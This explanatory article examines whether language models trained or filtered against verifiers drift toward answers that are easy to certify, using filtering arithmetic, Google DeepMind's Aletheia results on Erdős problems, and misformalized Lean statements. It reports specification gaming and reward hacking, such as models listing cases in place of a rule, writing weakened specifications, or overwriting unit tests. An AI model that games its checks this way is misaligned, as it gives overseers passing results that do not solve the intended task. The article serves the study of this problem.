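# Do models trained against verifiers drift toward answers that are easy to certify?

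## How a verifier's reward can favour easy answers over good ones

A verifier is a program, proof checker, test suite or second AI model that accepts, rejects or scores an answer. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. A test suite runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. For a competition mathematics problem, the verifier can be a few lines of code that compare the final number with an answer key. AI developers rely on verifiers because language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce answers much faster than people can read them.

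Developers can use a verifier to filter a model's answers or to train the model. In best-of-n sampling, which is a form of filtering, the model writes n answers to the same question and the user receives one that passed the verifier. This leaves the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check gives each answer a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the passing ones more probable. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, list unit tests for programs, exact matches for mathematics and retrieval-based checks of citations as typical reward signals. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits RLVR with driving the recent progress of reasoning models, which write out long working before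 they answer. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over answers.

Filtered answers can also be used for training. *V-STaR* (2024) describes an early example, the Self-Taught Reasoner of 2022. The model attempts every problem in a set, and the developer keeps the attempts whose final answer matches the key or whose code passes the tests, retrains the model on them, and repeats the process. This is cruder than most RLVR, which also learns from failures, but the difference may be small. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that training only on accepted answers performs competitively with GRPO, a popular RLVR algorithm that scores each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same problem.

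All these procedures select for answers that the verifier accepts. Even when the verifier never makes a mistake, those answers can differ from good answers to the question the person had in mind.

### Right verdicts on easier tasks

Suppose someone asks for a proof that the equation a² + b² = c² has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers. One proof multiplies the solution 3, 4, 5 by 2, 3, and so on, which gives 6, 8, 10, then 9, 12, 15, and infinitely many others. A proof checker will correctly accept this. But the person very likely wanted solutions that are not scaled copies of one another, and finding infinitely many of those takes more insight. The intended task is what the person wanted, and the multiplied triples are an easier substitute, meaning an answer that the verifier accepts but that addresses a weaker or different task.

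Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, classify proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers, which never accept a wrong answer, and unit tests as imperfect verifiers, which sometimes do. The distinction is sound, but a proof checker's guarantee covers only the statement as it was written down. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) treats correctness as relative to the verifier, including the software version and the rules for extracting a final answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* points out that verifiers for mathematics and code, which check the outcome, can reward a right result but not the reason the model arrived at it.

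A model can make a question easier by choosing an easier reading of it, or it can keep the intended reading and make a weaker claim. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested models on the second. They described toy trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and asked for a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the direction of each train: train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. A verifier that checks only whether the answer assigns the right direction to each given train accepts this list, even though it contains no rule.

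The same problem can arise in programming, where a verifier checks a program against a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. A specification usually includes postconditions, which are requirements on the output. If the only postcondition for a sorting program is that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A full specification would also require the output to contain the same items as the input. If the model also writes the specification, omitting this requirement can only make its program easier to accept.

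A model may also avoid hard cases by declining a difficult question, leaving a doubtful fact out of a biography, or writing a precondition that excludes the inputs its program cannot handle. Everything that remains may be true and properly checked, but the answer covers less, and a verifier that checks only the answer has no basis for marking it down.

None of this involves altering the verifier. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In its example, designers wanted a simulated robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over. The paper distinguishes this from reward tampering, in which a system manipulates the stored objective or the machinery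 that computes the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes the same distinction within reward hacking, the broader term. In coding, tampering means overwriting the unit tests or deleting the assertions that would fail. The distinction is not always sharp. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour, and its categories of gaming a training signal and breaking out of an environment's intended constraints overlap somewhat. Still, the remedies differ, since locking the test files stops a model from rewriting them but does nothing about the empty list.

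A better-known claim about verifiers comes from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, in which the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Wei names five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by degree. Sudoku has most of these and a new diet has few, so AI should master Sudoku first. Wei's law compares tasks, whereas the concern here is that some answers to the same task pass more easily than others. The law could hold even if models gave poor answers to every loosely stated question. The fourth property also excludes the problem by assumption, because a verifier whose verdict tracked quality closely would not favour easy answers over good ones.

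### The arithmetic of filtering

A small model makes the effect precise. Say that a question has several possible readings, and count a weaker claim or a sidestepped case as a reading too. The policy picks reading i with probability p_i. Given that reading, it produces an answer that the verifier accepts with probability s_i. The share of reading i among the accepted answers is then

p_i s_i / (p_1 s_1 + p_2 s_2 + … )

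The s_i depend on the model's skill as much as on the verifier. Even with a perfect proof checker, s is low for a hard theorem and high for a trivial one, because the model rarely finds a proof of the hard theorem.

In a hypothetical example, a model that has not yet been trained against a verifier attempts the intended reading of a task 90% of the time and an easier reading the other 10%. The verifier passes 2% of the attempts at the intended reading and 80% of the attempts at the easier one. Out of 1,000 attempts, it therefore accepts 18 answers to the intended reading and 80 to the easier one. About 82% of the accepted answers are to the easier reading, even though the model usually attempted what the person wanted.

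Drawing more samples does not help much. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves an exact formula for a filter that picks at random among accepted answers. Let a be the chance that a single sample is both right and accepted, and s the chance that the verifier accepts it, right or wrong. With N independent samples, the filter returns a right answer with probability (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N), which can never exceed a/s. If only answers to the intended reading count as right, a is 0.018 and s is 0.098 in the example. The filter then returns a right answer 1.8% of the time with one sample, 12% with ten, and never more than about 18% with any number. A hundred samples include a good answer to the intended reading 84% of the time, but the filter still returns an easy one four times out of five.

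The share of easy answers among those accepted depends heavily on the model's skill. If the model passed 40% of its attempts at the intended reading instead of 2%, and still strayed 10% of the time, easy answers would make up only 18% of those accepted. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar pattern in code, using HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks with extra hidden tests. They drew at least 200 solutions per task from weak and strong models, kept those that passed the original, thinner tests, and ran them on the hidden tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of these solutions that failed. The failed solutions also followed naming and layout conventions less well than the correct ones. The experiment did not train the models on these verdicts, so selecting among their outputs was enough to produce the pattern.

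### What training adds

Suppose the developer now retrains the model on the accepted answers. If the model learns to choose each reading as often as it appears in them, it picks the easy reading 82% of the time. A second round of filtering and retraining raises this to 99%. Each round multiplies the odds of the easy reading by 40, the ratio of the two acceptance rates, so the odds go from 1:9 to 40:9 to 1600:9.

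| | Model picks the easy reading | Verifier accepts | Attempts that solve the intended task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 9.8% | 1.8% |
| After one round | 82% | 66% | 0.37% |
| After two rounds | 99% | 80% | 0.01% |

To a developer who watches only the acceptance column, this is a great success.

The 99% figure depends on the questionable assumption that the acceptance rates stay at 2% and 80% while the model's choice of reading changes. On the question it trained on, a model that imitated its accepted answers perfectly would pass every time, whichever reading it chose. A second filter would then remove nothing, and the easy share would stay at 82%. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) state the general rule that filtering with a pass-or-fail verifier removes the rejected answers and leaves the accepted ones with the same relative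 probabilities they had in the original model. The easy share can climb to 99% only if the model's choice of reading transfers to new problems and its skill at hard ones does not.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) provides the theory for repeated rounds by analysing image generators that retrain on pictures people have picked. It shows that with many candidates per pick, each round multiplies an output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If the rounds continue indefinitely, the model concentrates on the highest-reward outputs among those the first model could produce. Replacing that factor with a reading's acceptance rate gives the table above. The paper also proves that mixing original data into every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of where it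 began, although the average reward still rises.

RLVR proper works by small steps along a gradient, and with two readings the gradient is short enough to derive. Let p now be the probability of the easy reading, and let a single adjustable number z control it through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The expected reward is p·s_easy + (1 − p)·s_hard, where s_hard belongs to the intended reading. Its slope in p is s_easy − s_hard, and the slope of p in z is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives the pull on z:

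p(1 − p)(s_easy − s_hard)

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the same form for a choice between good and bad solutions, with average advantages (rewards measured against the group) in place of acceptance rates. In the example, the pull starts at 0.09 × 0.78, or about 0.07, peaks at 0.195 when the model chooses the easy reading half the time, and shrinks as the model chooses it more often. The pull is zero at p = 0 because training cannot reinforce an answer that the model never produces.

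The pull towards the easy reading vanishes when both readings pass equally often. If the question rules out the easy reading, so that only answers to the intended one can pass, s_easy is zero and training pushes towards the intended task, though slowly because s_hard is small. A developer can also make the reward depend on quality, giving 1 for an accepted answer to the intended reading and a smaller amount w for an accepted answer to the easy one. The pull then becomes p(1 − p)(w·s_easy − s_hard). With the numbers above, it reverses only when w is below 0.025, which means an easy answer must receive less than a fortieth of the reward for a good one. A modest bonus for answering the intended reading would therefore not change the direction of training.

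Many RLVR set-ups include a penalty for moving away from the original model. Kruszewski and colleagues show that as this penalty gets small, the ideal solution approaches the original model with rejected answers filtered out. In the example, that means 82% of the answers to a given question would be easy ones. Some developers prefer to use no penalty, in which case nothing in the objective preserves the variety of accepted answers.

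The formula predicts that models will avoid hard questions only when the reward favours avoidance, as when declining earns partial credit (the break-even confidence is known as Chow's threshold) or when a shorter, safer answer scores as well as a full one. If declining earns nothing and a hard attempt passes 2% of the time, the reward favours attempting. Tu and colleagues report a shift towards attempting factual questions: DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unattempted, and DeepSeek-R1, its counterpart with reinforcement learning, left 81. Training may still be biased against hard questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites a finding that comparing answers within a group underestimates the advantage of good answers to hard prompts and overestimates it for easy ones. And when every answer in a group fails, the group yields no gradient, so the model learns nothing from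 the question.

Rad and colleagues give some support to the idea that training can overcome a verifier's random errors. In their analysis, noise slows learning but doesn't change its end point, as long as the verifier accepts good solutions more often than bad ones. Easier substitutes for good answers are a different case because they pass for the same reason every time, which makes their advantage systematic.

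Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when such an advantage does real damage. Write A for the share of answers the verifier accepts and q for the share of accepted answers that fail the intended task. The reward depends only on A. As the reward rises, the share of good answers, A(1 − q), falls exactly when A times the growth of q exceeds (1 − q) times the growth of A. This happens between the first two rows of the table. They trace the growth of q to two forces. First, bad answers contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted ones, so a large share promotes its own growth. Second, an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may also favour bad accepted answers over correct ones, or it may do the opposite, which can halt the growth. Drift is therefore not certain even with a loose verifier, and whether it occurs in a given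 system has to be tested by experiment.

### Telling the explanations apart

When easy answers appear among the accepted ones, three explanations should be tested. It may be a selection effect, in which the model hasn't changed but easier substitutes are over-represented because they pass more often. It may be training drift, in which the model produces easier substitutes more often after training than before. Or the task may have been faulty or ambiguous, so that the easy answer was a fair response to it as written. These explanations can also combine. A loosely worded problem allows an easy reading, filtering raises the share of answers that use that reading, and retraining on those answers can make the model produce them more often.

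Comparing all of a model's answers with those the verifier accepted shows the effect of selection. If 10% of all the answers are easy to certify rather than good, and 82% of the accepted ones are, the filter accounts for the difference. This comparison requires the rejected answers, which are seldom kept and published with the successes.

Measuring drift means comparing a model's raw answers before and after training, with the same questions, instructions and number of samples. Tu and colleagues found that researchers often give the trained model more samples than the original, count newly attempted questions as better reasoning, or test on problems that had leaked into the training data. When Tu and colleagues matched the conditions, several well-known gains shrank or disappeared. A more convincing design is to train two copies of one model and vary only the verifier, as Helff and colleagues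 did with the trains. One copy earned its reward from the check that accepts lists. For the other, the check first renamed the trains, so that a rule about red cars still worked but a list of names failed. The gap between the two checks began to widen partway through training for the first copy and stayed near zero for the second, which shows that the verifier caused the drift, though in one narrow domain. Their survey of finished models is weaker evidence, because the models differ in much besides RLVR. GPT-5 and Olmo 3, which had RLVR training, produced such lists, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 did not.

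The reward curve cannot show whether the verifier is accepting wrong answers. Moya and colleagues prove that even the complete training record, with every prompt, answer and verdict, looks the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong, because the verdicts are the same in both cases. To find out, somebody has to audit a sample of accepted answers against the intended task.

Identifying a faulty task requires checking whether the formal statement matches the meaning of the original problem. Researchers call a mismatch a misformalization, and the remedy is to correct the statement and give it to the same model again. If the faulty statement allowed both the easy reading and the intended one, the correction removes the easy reading, and the new test shows how often the model can solve the intended task. If the statement allowed only the easy reading, the model had no choice, so its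 answer is not evidence that it prefers easy work.

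## Erdős problems answered in their easiest reading

In December 2025 a team at Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematics research, on 700 problems listed as open in a public database. The team judged 63 of the answers valid, but only 13 addressed the problem as its author meant it. The other 50 proved something else, often something trivial.

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters before he died in 1996. The English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023. Erdős sometimes stated a problem ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) credits Bloom with working out the most sensible version of each. "Open" on the site means roughly that a mathematician searched for a published solution and found none.

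Two papers describe the experiment. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) introduces Aletheia and summarizes its results. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives a full case study of the Erdős problems. The papers explain the misreadings differently, which matters for judging whether training contributed to them.

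### How Aletheia works

Aletheia has three parts, each of which calls Google's Gemini model. A generator writes a candidate solution, a verifier looks for errors in it, and a reviser amends it. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a preset limit. All three parts work in ordinary mathematical prose. The verifier is a language model rather than a proof checker like Lean, so it can approve a wrong proof.

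Feng and colleagues based the design on their observation that Gemini often identifies a flaw in its own solution when the solution is presented without the long working that led to it. They suggest that training may have rewarded the model for guessing or bluffing, or that the working may make a wrong solution look more probable by seeming to support it. They did not test either explanation, and built the separate verifier because it helped in practice.

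The loop is a form of filtering. Unlike best-of-n sampling, it lets the generator keep trying after each rejection until an answer passes.

### From 700 problems to 13 answers

Aletheia worked through the 700 problems between 2 and 9 December and returned 212 answers. Most of the mathematicians who graded them were not specialists in the relevant fields, so they first quickly cut the pool to 27 candidates and left the careful grading to a few experts. The graders could not give a clear mark to 12 of the 212 answers, in some cases because the question was open-ended. The other 200 received the following grades.

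| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but for an unintended question | 50 | 25% |
| Valid, and for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The verifier was evidently lenient, since at least 137 of the 212 answers it approved were wrong. Of the valid answers, 79% solved a misreading of the question.

Even the 13 good answers were mostly easy. For five problems, Aletheia found a solution already in print. For four more, it worked out a solution that people later found in the literature. One of these, Erdős-397, is nearly identical to a problem from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team, and an offhand remark in a 1981 paper settles another, Erdős-1089. The other four results appear to be new, but two of them solve only part of a problem. The experts thought none of the four would make a research paper by itself, although human mathematicians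 later helped develop Aletheia's solution to Erdős-1051 into one. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. The procedure therefore selected for easy problems as well as easy readings of problems, as one would expect of a filter that passes whatever a model can prove.

The number of new results was once as high as nine. It later fell to five, then to four when the team reclassified Erdős-935 as a rediscovery. (The case study still includes that problem in its chapter on partly solved ones.) Every reduction came from checking the literature, not from finding a mathematical error.

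### Two explanations for the misreadings

Feng and colleagues list misreading among the weaknesses of current AI in the paper that introduces Aletheia. They write that when a question leaves room for ambiguity, the model tends to misinterpret it "in a way that is easiest to answer", even when a human expert would immediately see that this reading was not intended. They compare this with specification gaming and reward hacking.

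The case study gives a more mundane explanation. Some problems were too easy as stated, because the website had miscopied them or left something out, or because Erdős himself had. More often, Aletheia gave a technical term a different but equally legitimate meaning from the one used on Bloom's site. The site explains its usage, but the team had not passed these explanations on to Aletheia. Feng and colleagues give the examples of additive versus Dirichlet convolution and strong versus weak completeness.

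An invented problem shows how much such a choice can matter. For a set of numbers, additive convolution counts the ways to write n as a sum of two members, while Dirichlet convolution counts the ways to write it as a product of two members. The problem is whether the convolution of the primes is positive at every even number above 2. With additive convolution, this is Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742. With Dirichlet convolution, the answer is no, because 8 is not a product of two primes. Without information about which convolution is intended, a verifier has no logical basis for rejecting that one-line answer.

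"Complete" also has a weaker and a stronger sense. The powers of 2 are complete in the weaker sense, because every positive whole number is a sum of distinct powers of 2. In the stronger sense, a set must remain complete after losing any finite number of members. The powers of 2 do not, because without the number 1 they add up only to even numbers.

Unfamiliar conventions are a good explanation of why Aletheia misread so many questions, but not of why the misreadings were easy, since missing a convention can just as well make a problem harder. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) describes an AI checker that must justify every step of a proof. Tested on 21 research-level proofs, the checker rejected all the invalid ones but also failed to verify three valid ones, because it did not know what specialists take for granted. In one proof, experts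 in the field assume that a certain group is linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. The checker would not assume this, so it could not verify the proof. If Aletheia made the same mistake on an Erdős problem, it would be attempting a harder problem than Erdős had set and would probably fail, leaving no valid proof for the graders to count.

The complaint that an expert would have known better still has some merit. A one-line answer to a problem that has been open for decades is a sign of a misreading, and a mathematician would recheck the question. But users sometimes have a reason not to tell the model that a problem is open. Kevin Barreto, a co-author of the case study, and his friend Liam Price found in separate work that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer. Quanta Magazine reports that they learned to present the problem as easier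 than it was. A model prompted this way has less evidence that a quick solution might be wrong.

Joseph Myers pointed out in *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (Asher, 2026), a discussion of the study among users of the proof checker Lean, that formal proofs could help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 valid ones but would not do much to show which valid ones were interesting. Barreto replied that he had pushed for translating the answers into Lean automatically, but his colleagues turned this down because of the work needed to confirm that the formal statements were right. The mathematicians would still have had to compare each statement with what Erdős meant, which was already one of the slowest parts of the project.

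### A correct proof for a faulty question

The case study documents one misstated problem at length. Erdős-75 is about graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines joining some of them. The chromatic number of a graph is the fewest colours needed to give every vertex a different colour from its neighbours. An infinite graph may need infinitely many colours, and ℵ₁ (aleph-one) is the next size of infinity after the size of the set of whole numbers. An independent set is a group of vertices with no lines between them.

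The problem is whether a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours can have a large independent set within every large finite set of its vertices. Specifically, for every ε > 0 and all large enough n, any n vertices must include an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) vertices.

Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. For any function f, the theorem provides a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which every subgraph that needs at least k colours, for k of 3 or more, has at least f(k − 3) vertices. Aletheia chose f(x) = 2^(2^x), which grows extremely fast. A subgraph with n vertices can then need at most

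log₂(log₂ n) + 3

colours. Vertices of the same colour form an independent set, and the most common colour must cover at least n divided by the number of colours. A piece with a million vertices, for example, needs at most 7 colours and so has an independent set of at least 142,858. Since log₂(log₂ n) grows more slowly than any positive power of n, the independent set eventually exceeds n^(1−ε), whatever the value of ε.

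The proof is correct, but it answers a question Erdős did not mean to ask. The website copied the question from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated the problem, though he stated it correctly in two other papers. A stronger version of the problem asks for an independent set containing a fixed fraction of the n vertices. Feng and colleagues supply the missing condition for this version, which is that the graph must have only ℵ₁ vertices as well as needing ℵ₁ colours.

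That condition, which limits the graph to ℵ₁ vertices, rules out the construction that another internal model at Google DeepMind used to solve the stronger version as the website stated it. The construction starts from a very long ordered list. The vertices are pairs (x, y) with x before y, and a line joins (x, y) to (y, z). You can find a large independent set among any n of these pairs by tossing a coin for each entry in the list to decide whether it goes into a set A, then keeping the pairs whose first entry is in A and whose second is not. No line can join two of the kept pairs, because the entry they share would have to be both in A and outside it. Each pair has a one in four chance of being kept, so some outcome of the coin tosses keeps at least n/4 of them. But for the graph to need ℵ₁ colours, the list has to be much longer than ℵ₁, which gives the graph too many vertices to meet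 the condition. The proof also relied on an invalid step, which the team repaired by assuming the continuum hypothesis.

Erdős had already published a closely related result with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi. *On almost bipartite large chromatic graphs* (1982) shows that a graph can have an arbitrarily large chromatic number even if any n of its vertices include nearly n that can be coloured with two colours. The vertices of the more common colour form an independent set of almost n/2. The theorem puts no limit on the size of the graph, so Erdős probably did not mean to ask the question without a size limit again in 1995.

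Erdős-75 is therefore weak evidence that Aletheia tends toward easy readings. The statement it received had no harder reading, and the answer, though a short step from known work, was not trivial. The case study mentions a similar fault in Erdős-124 and says such errors are a minority of the misreadings, but gives no number.

### Whether filtering could explain the 50

The reading-choice model from the opening section lets us estimate how much misreading would explain these results. Its example assumed that 80% of attempts at an easy reading succeed, compared with 2% of attempts at the intended one. At those rates, if Aletheia misread 9% of the 700 problems as something easier, it would produce about 50 valid answers to easy readings and about 13 to the intended ones, which matches what the graders found.

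This shows that filtering is sufficient, but it does not show that 9% is the true figure. Write m for the share of problems that Aletheia misread as easier ones, and s_easy and s_hard for the success rates. The study then provides two equations:

700 · m · s_easy = 50

700 · (1 − m) · s_hard = 13

With three unknowns, many solutions fit. If every attempt at an easy reading succeeded, m would be 7%, its lowest possible value. If only one in five succeeded, m would be 36%, and it would be fair to call misreading a strong tendency. To decide between these, someone would have to go through the failed attempts and record how Aletheia read each question. The published figures do not include its readings for the 137 flawed answers or for the 488 problems where it returned nothing.

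The counts are also consistent with a model that has no bias towards easy readings. Suppose it misreads 18% of problems, half of them as something easier and half as something harder. The harder versions yield almost no valid proofs, so they drop out. That leaves about 50 answers to easier questions and 11 to the intended ones, and anyone who looked only at the valid proofs would conclude that the model always misreads problems as easier ones.

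Aletheia's loop makes such errors more likely to reach the final answers, because even if the generator rarely misreads a question, one misreading that passes is enough to end the search. Suppose it makes ten independent attempts at each problem, only 1% of attempts adopt an easy reading, and 80% of those succeed, against 0.2% of the rest. If the loop stops at the first success, about 54 of the 700 problems end with an easy answer and 13 with a good one. This estimate ignores flawed proofs that the verifier approves, and real attempts are not independent, because the reviser works from earlier drafts.

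The human graders also filtered the answers. Known misreadings made up 25% of the 200 answers they marked and 79% of those they found valid. If none of the flawed answers had misread its question, the whole increase would come from the graders removing bad proofs. The 79% describes what was left after two rounds of selection, so it should not be taken as the rate at which Aletheia misreads questions.

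Even so, reinforcement learning may well have made Gemini more inclined to settle for an easy reading. The comparison with specification gaming describes the answers well, because they satisfied the literal question and missed its purpose. But "reward hacking" suggests that a reward caused the behaviour, and the study has no evidence on that because it did not test a version of the same model from before such training on the same problems.

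Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think, Google's reasoning system, run on the same underlying model, so comparing them is the closest thing to a controlled test. Feng and colleagues gave Deep Think the 13 problems that Aletheia had answered as intended, and it solved 8 of them while using about twice as much compute per problem. Feng and colleagues do not report a similar test on the 50 misread problems, which would have shown whether Aletheia's loop produces more misreadings than Deep Think does. A simpler experiment would be to give Aletheia the conventions from Bloom's site and rerun those 50 problems. If most of the misreadings disappeared, the missing information would be their main cause, and training would explain few of them.

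### FirstProof and the questions left unanswered

Aletheia's next public test used better-specified problems. FirstProof is a set of ten research questions that academic mathematicians had answered in their own work but not yet published. They released the questions on 5 February 2026 and the solutions eight days later. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs, with different versions of Gemini, that each returned answers to the same six questions. For each question, most of the experts consulted judged the better of the two answers correct, though on one question two of the seven disagreed.

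Problem 5 is the relevant exception. Experts found its wording ambiguous. One run answered it correctly, while the other took the technical term "slice filtration" in an archaic sense. The graders recorded a misinterpretation and did not check whether the proof was otherwise valid, so it is hard to say whether the archaic reading was easier. The two runs also used different models, which confounds the comparison.

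Before the graders saw these answers, the team used another prompt to have Gemini check each one as an expert reviewer for a leading journal. They told it to analyse the problem independently and then search the solution line by line for fallacies, unstated assumptions and calculation errors. Gemini marked the misinterpreted answer to Problem 5 as correct and left it unchanged. It marked the other answer, which the experts later accepted, as needing repairs. This is a single case, but it illustrates how a second AI check can miss a misreading and find fault with an answer to the right question.

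Misreading was much rarer on FirstProof than on the Erdős problems, affecting one of the 12 answers from the two runs compared with at least 50 of 200. One possible reason is that the questions came from living specialists who already knew the answers, which left less room for old misprints and lost conventions. Another is that Aletheia had improved. Feng and colleagues describe the Gemini version behind the Erdős study, from November 2025, as substantially weaker than its January 2026 successor, and the agent's scaffolding had also changed. Greater skill alone would reduce the share of easy answers, as in the opening section's example. FirstProof has too few answers, on questions too different from the Erdős problems, to separate these effects.

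On the other four FirstProof questions, both runs returned nothing, either because Aletheia reported that it had found no solution or because it ran out of time. Feng and colleagues call this self-filtering a key design principle because they think many mathematicians would accept fewer answers in exchange for more reliable ones. On FutureMath Basic, an internal set of doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the questions and got more than 82% of those right. It also beat Deep Think on the same underlying model at every amount of computing the team tried, so its higher accuracy did not come merely from skipping questions.

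Aletheia can abstain in this way without being rewarded for it, because it returns no answer when the verifier rejects every attempt. This happens mostly on hard questions, where Aletheia fails more often. It also means that easy readings make up a larger share of the answers users see. When Aletheia cannot solve a problem, it usually returns nothing if it has read the problem correctly, but it can return a valid proof if it has misread the problem as an easier one. The 488 Erdős problems that produced no answer probably include many that Aletheia understood correctly.

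## Open problems with formal statements fixed in advance

A model cannot choose an easy reading of a question that somebody has already written in Lean, because Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every step, accepts only a proof of the exact statement in the file. In the opening section's terms, answers to any other reading have an acceptance rate of zero, so fixed statements should prevent the kind of misreading that filled Aletheia's results. But *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a checked proof does not show that the statement captures the intended problem. A faulty statement may already contain the easy reading when the model starts work.

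### Two Erdős problems with missing conditions

In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave a Lean statement of Erdős-124 to Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic. Within hours, Aristotle produced a proof that Lean accepted.

The problem starts with a set of whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to 1 or more. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Each number has a list of powers, which starts 1, 3, 9, 27 for 3; 1, 4, 16, 64 for 4; and 1, 7, 49, 343 for 7. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once.

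A known result called Brown's criterion settles this quickly. Sort all the entries into one increasing sequence that starts with 1. If no entry exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1, every positive whole number is a sum of distinct entries. Now take any entry x. The powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), so the smaller entries from all the lists together add up to at least

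(x − 1) · (1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + …) ≥ x − 1

which is what the criterion requires.

The version that Erdős and three co-authors published in 1996 is harder because it excludes the smallest powers, including the 1s. For 3, 4 and 7, removing the 1s lowers the guaranteed total from x − 1 to x − 4, and the argument fails. Erdős left this condition out when he repeated the problem in two collections in 1997. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Thomas Bloom speculates that Erdős miswrote the problem, but finds it strange that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument. Bloom had put the problem on the website without trying to solve it.

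The Lean statement came from Formal Conjectures, a public library of formal problem statements that Google DeepMind maintains. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about the library, reports that the statement included an unintended extra hypothesis, which Aristotle's proof did not use.

Since the statement allowed only the easy version, this result is not evidence that Aristotle tends to choose easy problems. It does suggest that provers solve the easier problems first. Bloom assumed that people were running provers on many Erdős problems, expected almost all of those runs to fail, and placed Aristotle's two early successes, Erdős-124 and Erdős-481, at the easy end. A problem with a missing condition is more likely than most to be among the few that are solved.

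Erdős-728 is more informative because the same AI system attempted two versions of it. The problem asks how far a + b can exceed n when a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)! and the whole numbers a and b are both larger than some small fraction of n. Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The interesting cases have an excess of around log n. But under the source's wording, a = b = n is also a valid answer, because the two products are then identical and the excess is n.

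On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof of one version of Erdős Problem #728, which Aristotle had built from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that the problem was vaguely worded on the website, and that forum users considered the proof a partial result because it covered only one version, possibly not the intended one. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument would extend to the version the forum had agreed on. By 6 January Aristotle had a formal proof in which a and b lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, and the excess a + b − n lies between two chosen multiples of log n. Barreto confirmed that no human had supplied a mathematical idea.

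This was in effect the test the opening section recommended for a faulty task, correcting the statement and giving it to the same model. The system solved the corrected problem too, so its first answer did not show the limit of its ability. But forum participants agreed on the corrected statement only after seeing the first proof, and it turned out to be easy to prove with the method. Terence Tao noted that the argument also works when the excess is far larger than any multiple of log n. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, counts the problem among minor open problems that were solved with known methods.

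### How formal statements go wrong

*Formal Conjectures* sorts misformalizations into three levels according to where the fault arose. Contributors had fixed 291 of them by the time of the paper.

| Level | Fault | Example | Cases fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | The source was accurate and explicit, but the Lean version differs from it | A definition of polynomials with only odd coefficients, which no polynomial satisfied | 252 |
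| Underspecified | The source was accurate but left out a detail | A problem about large N, which the Lean version posed for every N | 23 |
| Source | The source did not say what its author meant | Erdős-728 | 16 |

The polynomial example shows how small a translation error can be. Lean treats a polynomial as having infinitely many coefficients, all of them zero above its degree. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the condition, and any claim about all such polynomials was therefore true. Other errors arose because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 in natural-number arithmetic. The largest group, 140 cases, includes missing hypotheses and misplaced quantifiers such as "for every" and "there exists".

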